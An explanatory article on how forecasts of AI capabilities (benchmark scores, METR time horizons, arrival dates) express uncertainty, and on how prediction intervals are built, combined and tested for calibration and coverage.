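# Calibration and Coverage of AI Capability Forecasts Used in Governance

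## Capability forecasts, prediction intervals and the decisions that rest on them

A capability forecast is a dated, checkable statement about what AI systems will be able to do. It usually gives a test score, another measured quantity, or the date when a particular ability will arrive. Governments and AI companies plan around these forecasts because laws and safeguards take a long time to prepare. How much a plan can rely on a forecast depends on how uncertain the forecast is. Forecasters express that uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range that they say will contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can count how many of the intervals contained them.

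Forecasts can be counted as right or wrong only if they were precise when made. In spring 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that AI models' best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of academic knowledge, had risen from 13.4% at the test's release in early 2025 to 44.7%. It guessed that models might begin to approach full marks "in a year or two". That guess is sensible, but nobody could check it later because it doesn't specify a score, date or probability. A proper forecasting question has written criteria, and its resolution is the settling of the question by those criteria. A forecast's lead time is the time between making it and learning the outcome.

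### Scores, time horizons and dates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, and the result is usually a percentage. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the new model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A hypothetical forecast for that benchmark might give an 80% probability that the best public model on December 31, 2027 will score between 80% and 92%.

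Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, and models now get close to that quickly. OpenAI reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the top models bunch together near full marks. A score forecast made further ahead than that will often resolve near 100%, and a planner learns very little from such a result about how capable the models have become.

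Measuring tasks in human working time is one way round the ceiling. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit evaluator defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, that the system completes with a given probability, normally 50%. METR runs the system six times on each of its tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the system's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

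P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. Setting it to 80% gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/β), so with β = 1 the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. People often misread the figure as the length of time an AI system can work unattended. It is a measure of difficulty, and on tasks they can do, METR finds, the systems are typically several times faster than people.

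Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Doublings do not always represent equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so the problem mostly affects comparisons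 with older, weaker models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them by Epoch AI's count in June 2026. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of systems that have taken several of them, and a system scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in its newsletter of November 11, 2026.

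Forecasters of the index have to allow for changes in published scores, because Epoch AI refits all the values together as new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while the November newsletter gave it 169. A three-point difference can change whether a forecast counts as correct, so good question writers specify which edition of the index they will use.

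Forecasts of arrival dates are the hardest of these to resolve. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Outsiders cannot easily observe such a preference.

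Forecasters often give the probability that a capability will arrive by each of several years. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects such numbers from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Its June 26, 2026 edition listed a 32% chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across cognitive work) would arrive before 2028, 55% before 2030, 80% before 2039 and 84% before 2046. Each date is a quantile, the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability, so the start of 2039 is the 80% quantile. Subtracting 32% from 80% gives a 48% chance of arrival between the start of 2028 and the end of 2038. A 90% interval would have to extend past the last date on the list, because the forecasters left a 16% chance that the event comes after 2045 or never. The list also has 78% for "before 2040", which is lower than the 80% for "before 2039".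 The two figures are inconsistent if they describe the same event, so presumably different people answered the two questions, perhaps under different criteria.

All of these measures are only indirect evidence of what a government wants to know, so an accurate forecast of a benchmark can still mislead someone who reads it as a forecast about jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at 80% success, time horizons inferred from the index are 33 times longer than those OpenAI finds on its own internal work. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because it depends on converting index values into time horizons.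 The direction of the gap is more believable, because METR has also found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

### Prediction, confidence and credible intervals

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) contains two ranges that look alike but mean different things. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the 20% and 80% quantiles were about 15 and 40 hours, which makes 15 to 40 hours a 60% prediction interval. By March, METR had measured the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that already existed, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

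A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a quantity that has a definite value now but can't be observed exactly. The 95% in a 95% interval describes the method, which would produce intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time if researchers repeated it many times on fresh data. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and runs at random from its own data, recomputing the time horizon each time, and taking the interval from the spread of the results. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. On the older task set, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. METR had since raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, and more data makes a confidence interval narrower.

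More data does much less for a prediction interval. Suppose that *n* past measurements have an average *m* and a standard deviation *s*, that they follow a bell curve, and that the next one will come from the same source. For reasonably large *n*, the 95% intervals are about

- confidence interval for the true average: *m* ± 1.96 *s*/√*n*
- prediction interval for the next measurement: *m* ± 1.96 *s*√(1 + 1/*n*)

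With *s* = 10 and *n* = 100, the confidence interval extends about 2 units either side of *m* and the prediction interval about 20. As *n* grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval never gets narrower than 19.6 units either side. AI forecasters are in a worse position, because the next model is not drawn from the same distribution as earlier ones. It is easy to mistake a confidence interval around a fitted trend for a prediction interval for the next point, which makes the future look far more certain than it is.

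Confidence intervals also leave out errors that the method does not model. METR's bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exactly known. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, let those times vary and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more robust to these choices than the estimate of a model's current time horizon. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, estimates that the sampling error from having only about 230 tasks is often a factor of two in both directions.

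A credible interval is a Bayesian range for an unknown quantity. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the quantity before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the resulting probability, so the analyst can say that the quantity has a 95% chance of lying in the range, given the prior and the model. A particular confidence interval does not justify that claim. Bayesian methods can also produce prediction intervals. A prediction interval is a range for a future outcome, so people can later check whether the outcome fell inside it. Nobody will ever learn the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, but METR can publish a figure for the best model at the end of a year.

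That published figure will have its own measurement error, which a prediction interval has to account for. If the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 implies a 60% range whose upper end is about three times its lower end. The upper end of Cotra's forecast was 2.7 times the lower. The measurement error for a single model was therefore about as wide as the whole forecast, which left almost no allowance for uncertainty about progress. The comparison is rough, since two models tested on the same tasks share much of their measurement error, but METR had changed its tasks by November, which adds new error.

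### Coverage, calibration and sharpness

A working week is about 40 hours, so the latest measurements are near the top of Cotra's range. Even a clear miss would prove little about a forecaster without many other intervals to judge by, because a 60% interval should miss four times in ten.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for ten benchmark scores, and six of the intervals contain the outcome. The nominal coverage, the probability the forecaster stated, is 80%. The empirical coverage, the share of intervals that contained the outcome, is 60%. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. If the gap persisted, the forecaster would be showing overprecision, which means giving intervals too narrow for their stated coverage. Ten forecasts are a small sample, however. If the outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster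 would still get six or fewer about one time in eight by chance. The outcomes may not be independent, because one surprising model release could push half of them outside their intervals at once.

Good coverage is also easy to fake. The table compares four imaginary forecasters on the same ten benchmarks, each scored from 0 to 100. All of them label their intervals 80%.

| Forecaster | Intervals | Contain the outcome | Average width |
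|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 points wide every time | 6 of 10 | 10 points |
| B | 0 to 100 every time | 10 of 10 | 100 points |
| C | 0 to 100 on eight benchmarks, 0 to 1 on two | 8 of 10 | about 80 points |
| D | 24 points wide every time | 8 of 10 | 24 points |

B's intervals always contain the outcome, but they are too wide to be informative. C is worse in a way, because its record matches the promised 80% exactly even though the forecaster used no knowledge of AI. Both lack sharpness, which is how narrow the intervals are, whether or not they contain the outcome. A's intervals are sharp but miss too often. D is the best choice, because the aim is the narrowest intervals that still contain the outcome as often as the forecaster says they will.

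A forecaster can give good medians but poor intervals. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a median of 70 and an 80% interval of 68 to 72 for each of five benchmarks, and the scores are 58, 66, 71, 75 and 83. The scores average 70.6, so the medians were accurate on average, but only one score fell inside its interval. These forecasts would be useful to someone who needed a typical value, but someone who had prepared only for scores up to 72 would be badly unprepared for 83.

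### Acting before the outcome is known

A legislature needs months or years to pass a rule, and the agency that enforces it then needs to find staff who understand the systems. Companies need time to build and test safeguards. If they all wait until a dangerous capability has been measured, they will be late by that whole period, so preparation has to start from a forecast. The OECD observes that policy makers worldwide recognise the need to assess AI capabilities, and that the EU's AI Act requires regular monitoring. Monitoring shows what models can do today, while the EU Code of Practice also has companies estimate when their models will reach more dangerous levels of capability. The uncertainty in such an estimate matters a great deal when preparation takes a year or more. For models released since 2023, METR found in January 2026 that the time horizon doubled every 131 days, with a confidence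 interval from 107 to 161. Over one year, the slow end of that interval multiplies the time horizon by about 5 and the fast end by about 11. Over two years the factors are 23 and 113, before any allowance for the trend itself speeding up or breaking. An agency that plans for the middle value, about 48, would have safeguards built for tasks less than half as long as those at the fast end.

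## How forecasters set an interval

METR's range for the doubling time covers only uncertainty about the slope of one fitted line. An interval for a future result also has to allow for new models landing above or below the trend, for the fitted line having the wrong shape, and for the trend changing after the forecast. Forecasters can get an interval by fitting a trend model, by simulating the causes of progress, by asking people, or by measuring how wrong earlier forecasts were. These methods differ mostly in which uncertainties they include in the interval. A change in the trend is the hardest uncertainty for all of them to account for.

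### Fitting a trend

Suppose a forecaster has 12 quarterly scores on some benchmark and fits a straight line to them. The residuals, which are the gaps between the scores and the line, have a standard deviation *s* of 3 points. (The numbers are invented.) If the residuals follow a bell curve, the interval for a score at a later date *d* is

forecast ± *z* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n* + (*d* − *m*)²/*Q*)

Here *n* is the number of scores, *m* is the average of their dates, and *Q* is the sum of those dates' squared distances from *m*. The multiplier *z* is 1.28 for 80% coverage and 1.64 for 90%. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new score around the line, 1/*n* for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope, which matters more at longer lead times. Scatter alone would give an 80% interval of ±3.8 points. The full formula gives ±5.0 points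 a year ahead and ±5.9 two years ahead. Both of these intervals should be a little wider, because *s* is estimated from only 12 scores.

Chatfield (1998) judges in *Prediction Intervals* that uncertainty about a model's parameters can matter with fewer than about 50 observations, especially at long lead times. Fithian's re-analysis of METR's data had only 26 AI systems, so AI forecasters should include this uncertainty in their intervals. For a quantity that grows by percentages, such as METR's time horizon, the forecaster fits a line to the logarithms and converts the ends of the interval back to the original units. A forecast of 40 hours, within a factor of two either way, then has an interval of 20 to 80 hours. The conversion makes the interval lopsided but doesn't change its coverage.

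The formula has no term for the chance that a straight line is the wrong model. Chatfield describes how the statistician Draper compared forecasts of the 1990 oil price from ten econometric models, using data up to 1980. None of the ten intervals contained the actual price. Draper's analysis attributed only about 20% of the total variance to uncertainty about the future within a chosen model, normally the only part that analysts count. If that figure is right, an interval that accounted for all the variance would be more than twice as wide. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* found the same problem in 1,001 data series from a contest between forecasting methods. The share of observations outside the intervals was about what theory predicted while the models were being fitted, but much higher in real forecasting.

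Chatfield still prefers the formula because it is simple, but he recommends 80% or 90% intervals instead of 95%, since the far tails depend most on the assumed bell curve. He also wants forecasters to state openly that they are assuming the future will be like the past. Readers still have to guess how much wider the interval should be if the trend might break.

### Simulating the causes of progress

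A structural model is a set of equations for what drives progress, such as growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution. A computer draws a value for every input, runs the equations forward to the target date, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 80% of the results form an 80% interval.

For example, suppose computing power grows by 0.4 powers of ten a year, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and algorithmic efficiency by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If each tenfold gain in the two combined adds 10 points to a capability index, the index rises by 18 points on average over two years. The 80% interval is ±5.7 points if the two growth rates vary independently. If they always run high or low together, perhaps because both depend on investment, the interval is ±7.7 points, about a third wider. Few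 readers would notice which assumption a published forecast makes.

Simulation is most useful where no formula exists. The forecaster can also draw the random errors from a model's past residuals, which avoids assuming a bell curve but doesn't always help. Chatfield cites work by Meade and Islam on growth curves in which intervals from resampled residuals were far too narrow. Growth curves are S-shaped, and people often fit them to quantities that have a ceiling, as benchmark scores do.

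A structural model can include a change in the trend, for instance as a yearly chance that investment stalls or that automated research speeds up progress. The modeller has to judge how large that chance is, and running more simulations does not improve the judgement. But the chance is an explicit number, so a critic can alter it and see how the interval changes. Anything the modeller did not think of has no effect on the interval's width. Forecasters can rely less on one set of equations by weighting several plausible models and combining their results, a technique called Bayesian model averaging.

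### Asking one person or a panel

Forecasters can give quantiles directly, as Cotra did with 15, 24 and 40 hours. For an arrival date, an analyst often has only three answers from each person and fits a curve to them to estimate the probabilities for other years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, used gamma distributions, a family of skewed curves that start at zero.

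Someone who sets an interval by judgement can allow for anything, including a break in the trend that no data set contains. But nobody else can tell whether they did, or how much it widened the interval. Chatfield notes that such intervals also tend to be too narrow.

With a panel, an analyst has to merge the members' distributions, and the choice of method can matter more than anything the members said about their own uncertainty. Averaging quantiles means taking everyone's 10% quantile and averaging those values, then doing the same for the other quantiles. Averaging probabilities means taking a possible outcome, such as a score below 60, and averaging the probabilities that the members give it. If *F*₁ to *F*ₖ are the members' cumulative distributions (each gives the probability of an outcome at or below *x*), the two rules are

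- average of quantiles: *F*⁻¹(*p*) = (1/*k*) Σ *F*ᵢ⁻¹(*p*)
- average of probabilities: *F*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *F*ᵢ(*x*)

Two imaginary panel members, Ana and Ben, forecast the same benchmark score. Both use bell curves with a standard deviation of 5 points, but Ana's is centred on 60 and Ben's on 80.

| Forecast | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 53.6 | 60 | 66.4 | 12.8 |
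| Ben | 73.6 | 80 | 86.4 | 12.8 |
| Average of quantiles | 63.6 | 70 | 76.4 | 12.8 |
| Average of probabilities | 55.8 | 70 | 84.2 | 28.4 |

The average of the quantiles is as narrow as either member's own interval and is centred on 70, a score both members think unlikely. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains why. When analysts average probabilities, the variance of the result is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means, here 25 + 100 = 125. When they average quantiles, the distance between the members' means doesn't affect the variance, which here stays at 25. If Ben moved his centre to 95, the interval would shift but not widen.

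Averaging probabilities produces a range that is too wide if every forecaster on the panel is well calibrated, as *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows mathematically. The paper also notes that the method can suit a panel of overconfident experts, because the extra width offsets their narrow intervals. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* used forecasts of economic growth and inflation from a long-running survey of professional forecasters, and its results favoured averaging quantiles.

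Cooke tested both rules on 49 studies in which experts also answered questions with known answers. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of the averaged quantiles in 28 studies and of the averaged probabilities in 2. Most of the 530 experts failed the same test individually, so the wider intervals from averaging probabilities would help these panels. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, review results that favor one rule in some cases and the other in others, sometimes within a single field such as electricity prices. They propose a compromise between the two averages, chosen using past data. Without such data on a panel's AI forecasts, averaging probabilities seems the safer default, since people's intervals are usually too narrow and disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

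This choice has affected the results of AI surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) averaged probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, took the median of each parameter of the fitted gamma curves. This gave a steeper combined curve, and so a narrower range of years, than averaging probabilities would have. The difference between the two surveys' headline ranges therefore partly reflects how they combined the forecasts. The 2017 survey also published 95% bands around its combined curve, calculated by resampling the respondents. These bands are confidence intervals for the panel's average opinion, not prediction intervals for when the event will happen.

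### Measuring past errors

A past-error interval takes its width from how wrong earlier forecasts of the same kind were. Williams and Goodman published a procedure for this in 1971, which Chatfield describes roughly as follows:

1. Fit the forecasting model to the early part of the record and forecast what comes next.
2. Compare the forecasts with what happened and write down the errors.
3. Add one more observation to the early part, refit the model and forecast again, until the record runs out.
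4. Sort the errors separately for each lead time and use their percentiles as the ends of the interval.

The model is fitted without the data it is forecasting, so its errors reflect wrong parameters, a wrong model shape and any change of trend during the record, and the forecaster doesn't have to list these causes or estimate them separately. Williams and Goodman tried the procedure on the number of business telephone lines in service and found that the errors looked more like a skewed gamma distribution than a bell curve. Gardner (1988) remarked that the procedure was so tedious that nobody appeared to have reported using it since. Computers have removed that obstacle, and Chatfield reports that intervals of this kind have been less likely to be too narrow than those from formulas.

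Conformal prediction adds an exact rule for choosing the percentile. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The forecaster fits a model to one part of the data and calculates its absolute errors (their sizes, ignoring the sign) on another part. With *n* such errors and a desired coverage *c*, the half-width of the interval is the error with rank

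⌈(*n* + 1) × *c*⌉

counting up from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

A forecaster might have ten past forecasts of benchmark scores, each made one year ahead, with errors (outcome minus forecast) of −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11 points. Ignoring sign, the errors in order of size are 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 11.

| Coverage | 11 × coverage | Rank | Half-width |
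|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.8 | 9 | 8 points |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10 | 11 points |
| 95% | 10.45 | 11 | no finite value |

A new forecast of 70 therefore gets an 80% interval of 62 to 78 and a 90% interval of 59 to 81. The ranking rule gives no finite 95% interval, because that would require an eleventh error and there are only ten. A bell curve fitted to the same errors would give a 95% half-width of about 10.5 points. This is less than the ranking rule's 90% half-width of 11 points, but the apparent precision comes entirely from the assumed shape of the tails.

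*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains the use of *n* + 1. If the new error is the same kind of thing as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of being no larger than the ninth-smallest old error and a 10 in 11 chance (91%) of being no larger than the tenth. In the remaining 9% of cases it is larger than every old error, and the old errors give no indication of how large. More generally, if no two errors are equal, the coverage lies between *c* and *c* + 1/(*n* + 1), as *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) states.

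A finite interval requires (*n* + 1) × *c* to be no more than *n*, so *n* must be at least *c*/(1 − *c*). That means at least 4 past errors for 80% coverage, 9 for 90%, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With exactly the minimum number, the half-width equals the largest past error, so a single bad forecast determines the width of the interval. An organisation that makes one forecast a year would need 19 years of results to offer a 95% interval with this method.

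Small samples also make coverage less reliable for any one forecaster, because the guarantee is an average over all the sets of past errors a forecaster might have had. With ten independent errors, about one forecaster in seven would by chance get an "80%" interval whose true coverage is below 70%.

The interval can also account for whether past forecasts were too high or too low. In the example, they were more often too low, so an 80% interval built from the signed errors runs from 6 points below the new forecast to 11 above. But a 90% interval that leaves 5% at each end requires at least 19 past errors, instead of the 9 needed when direction is ignored.

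### When the pace changes

The conformal guarantee holds for any forecasting model, however inaccurate, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old errors and the new one is equally likely. Exchangeable errors need not be independent. Suppose the ten errors above came from ten benchmarks in the same year, and one strong model release pushed them all up. They could still be a fair guide to the error on an eleventh benchmark chosen at random from that year, but they would be a poor guide to errors next year, when there may be no such release, or a much bigger one.

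A change in the pace of progress breaks exchangeability. If progress sped up and the forecaster's trend line fell 10 points further behind each year's outcome, the ten errors would become 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 18 and 21. The 8-point half-width, which contained nine of the original ten errors, would contain three of these, and the 11-point half-width would contain five. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) reports a real case in data on Australian electricity use, where the coverage of standard conformal intervals fell far below the 90% target for a long stretch.

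They recommend giving recent errors more weight, which limits the loss of coverage if older errors are less like the next one. But this effectively leaves the forecaster with fewer errors. A 90% interval is finite only if the weights add up to at least nine. If the newest error has a weight of 0.9 and each earlier error counts 10% less than the one after it, the total stays below nine however long the record is, so the forecaster never gets a finite interval. The total is even lower if the weights shrink faster or the record is short, as AI forecasters' records are.

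Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, took a different approach, in which the forecaster widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. Let α be the miss rate that the forecaster wants in the long run, say 10%, and αₜ the rate used to set the interval at step *t*. After each outcome the forecaster updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

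where missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how strongly the forecaster reacts. With their γ of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05, so nine successes cancel one miss. They applied the method to the daily volatility of 12 stocks, and it kept coverage close to 90% throughout. Intervals without the update failed badly on some of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

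Their guarantee needs no exchangeability at all. Over *N* forecasts, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (*N*γ)

whatever happens in the world. With a starting rate α₁ of 10% and γ = 0.005, this comes to 181/*N*. Guaranteeing a miss rate within five percentage points of the target would take 3,620 forecasts, which is about 14 years of daily stock prices or 300 years of monthly AI forecasts. This is a worst case, and actual performance may be much better, but a planner with 20 resolved forecasts gets no guarantee from it.

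Raising γ to 0.1 cuts the requirement to 200 forecasts. But a single miss then lowers αₜ from 10% to 1%, so the next interval needs 99% coverage, which requires 99 past errors under the split conformal rule. Another miss would push αₜ below zero, where the method gives an infinite interval. The long-run miss rate can match its target because some intervals are too wide to be useful, much as forecaster C got a perfect record in the earlier table.

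Adaptive conformal inference therefore restores average coverage after a lasting change of pace, provided that outcomes arrive quickly. It can't predict the change. With a lead time of one year, the first miss is seen a year after the forecast, and by then the forecaster has issued another year of intervals that are too narrow. The update is also the same whether the outcome misses the interval by 1 point or by 30. Average coverage can be correct even when misses come in long runs. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found that 80% intervals from three forecasting systems for bicycle rentals had coverage below 60% in some periods, mostly because errors grew in the busy summer months. They got steadier coverage than adaptive conformal inference by modelling the size of recent errors, which works when large errors come in clusters.

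Simply widening the intervals sometimes works better than a principled rule when the record of past forecasts is short. *TEMPER* (Vercellino, 2026) tested a forecasting system whose 90% intervals contained only 54% of outcomes. Doubling their width raised coverage to 92%, while a split conformal rule based on absolute errors reached only 83%, with even wider intervals. The test had just 24 forecasts on artificial data, and nobody could have known beforehand that two was the right factor. It does show that the conformal guarantee offers little protection when it relies on a few past errors and conditions are changing.

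## How calibration and coverage are tested

The forecasting system in the last example put about 13 of 24 outcomes inside its 90% intervals. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tries, so it is clear without a careful test that the intervals were too narrow. Less extreme records do need a careful test, because luck can make a calibrated forecaster look poor or a poor one look calibrated.

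### Counting hits

Suppose a forecaster has given 20 intervals with 90% nominal coverage, and 14 of them contained the outcome. If the forecaster is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution:

P(*x* misses) = C(*n*, *x*) × α^*x* × (1 − α)^(*n* − *x*)

Here *n* is the number of intervals, α is the stated miss rate (10%), and C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* intervals out of *n*. The probabilities of 6 or more misses add up to 1.1%. This differs from the probability that the forecaster is calibrated, which also depends on how common overprecision is. The count also leaves out measurement error, which can by itself move a result into or out of an interval.

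Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, turned the count into a test for the models that banks use to forecast trading losses. If *a* = *x*/*n* is the observed miss rate, the statistic is

LR(coverage) = 2 × [*x* ln(*a*/α) + (*n* − *x*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − α))]

The likelihood-ratio statistic is zero when the observed miss rate equals the stated one and grows as the two diverge in either direction, so the test can also detect intervals that are too wide. With a long record, a calibrated forecaster gets a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 90% intervals, six misses in 20 forecasts give a value of 6.1.

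The 3.84 threshold is unreliable for short records. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, notes that the formula breaks down when there are no misses, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. Using the limiting value gives 4.2 for 20 hits out of 20, so the test would reject the forecaster at the 5% level, even though a calibrated forecaster gets 20 out of 20 about 12% of the time. Exact binomial probabilities are better for records this short.

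Even long records don't guarantee a clear answer. According to Campbell, Kupiec found that when a model's miss rate is 3% instead of the stated 1%, a test on one year of daily data detects the problem only 65% of the time. Two years of data raise this to about 90%.

### When misses come in runs

A forecaster who misses 4 times with 20 intervals at 80% has exactly the promised coverage, and Kupiec's statistic is zero. If the four misses came one after another, though, the forecaster was probably slow to react to some change. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that testing average coverage alone is not enough when the size of errors varies over time. His test for independence asks whether a miss is more likely just after another miss. With a run of four misses in the middle of the record, the 19 pairs of neighbouring intervals look like this:

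| Previous interval | Next one missed | Next one hit | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Hit | 1 | 14 | 7% |

A likelihood ratio, LR(independence), compares how well two separate miss rates explain the pairs with how well a single rate does. It comes to 7.7 here, well above 3.84. The test for conditional coverage adds the two statistics:

LR(conditional) = LR(coverage) + LR(independence)

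The threshold for the sum is 5.99 because the sum tests two properties at once. This forecaster's total is 0 + 7.7 = 7.7, so the forecaster fails despite perfect average coverage.

Overlapping forecasts make this test harder to use on AI. If someone forecasts every quarter with a lead time of one year, each forecast period overlaps with the next three, so one surprising model release could cause four misses in a row. An ideal forecaster would have such runs too. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point out that the results of ideal forecasts made *k* steps ahead can depend on each other up to *k* − 1 steps apart. The analyst can avoid the overlap by testing every fourth forecast, but this leaves only 5 of the 20.

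Adding the independence test to the coverage test improves detection only modestly, even when data are plentiful. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, simulated 250 days of financial returns with changing volatility and applied both the coverage test and the conditional test to seven wrong risk models. The conditional test rejected every wrong model more often than the coverage test did, but never by more than about ten percentage points. It rejected one model 92% of the time and another only 7%, barely above the 5% rate at which it rejects a correct model. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, developed a newer test of the same properties that performs well in small simulated samples. It can extract more information from a short record, but it still needs misses, and 20 well-calibrated 90% intervals produce only about two.

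### Where outcomes fall in the forecast distribution

Coverage tests record only whether the outcome fell inside an interval. If the forecaster gave a full probability distribution, an analyst can see where in it each outcome fell. The probability integral transform (PIT) is

*u* = *F*(*y*)

where *y* is the outcome and *F*(*y*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to results at or below it. For a bell curve centred on 70 with a standard deviation of 5, a score of 77 gives *u* = 0.92. A calibrated forecaster's values of *u* spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is roughly flat. Other shapes suggest particular faults:

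| Histogram | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| U-shaped, tall at both ends | Distributions too narrow |
| Hump in the middle | Distributions too wide |
| Rising to the right | Outcomes higher than forecast |
| Falling to the right | Outcomes lower than forecast |

For benchmark scores, bars that rise to the right mean that the forecaster underestimated progress.

Forecasts can be bad even when their histogram is flat. In an example from Hamill, an imaginary master forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, one too low, and one makes the distribution too wide. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 of these forecasts. Every forecast was wrong, but the faults cancelled out, so the histogram looked flat and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of the outcomes.

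Short records have the opposite problem. Their histograms look uneven even when the forecaster is calibrated. With 20 forecasts and ten bars, at least one bar will typically be empty by chance. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, advises using fewer bars for smaller samples. Gneiting and colleagues consider a cumulative plot of the *u* values adequate for small samples if the departures from flatness are large. If a forecaster publishes only the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the analyst can check whether about 10% of outcomes fall below the lowest, 40% in each of the two middle ranges and 10% above the highest.

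Formal tests of flatness also exist, but they are not always helpful. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) calls one such test, the Anderson-Darling test, overly strict in practice. Forecasts made on the same date may also violate the test's assumptions.

Checking each quantile separately can reveal faults that an interval's coverage hides, since an interval can have the right coverage even when both its ends are too low or both too high. *t0* (Meyer, Sole et al., 2026) tested a general forecasting model on 97 tasks. The model's 80% intervals were close to their target, containing 78.4% of outcomes. But 10.9% of outcomes, instead of about 1%, fell below the reported 1% quantile, because the software returned the 10% quantile in place of any lower one.

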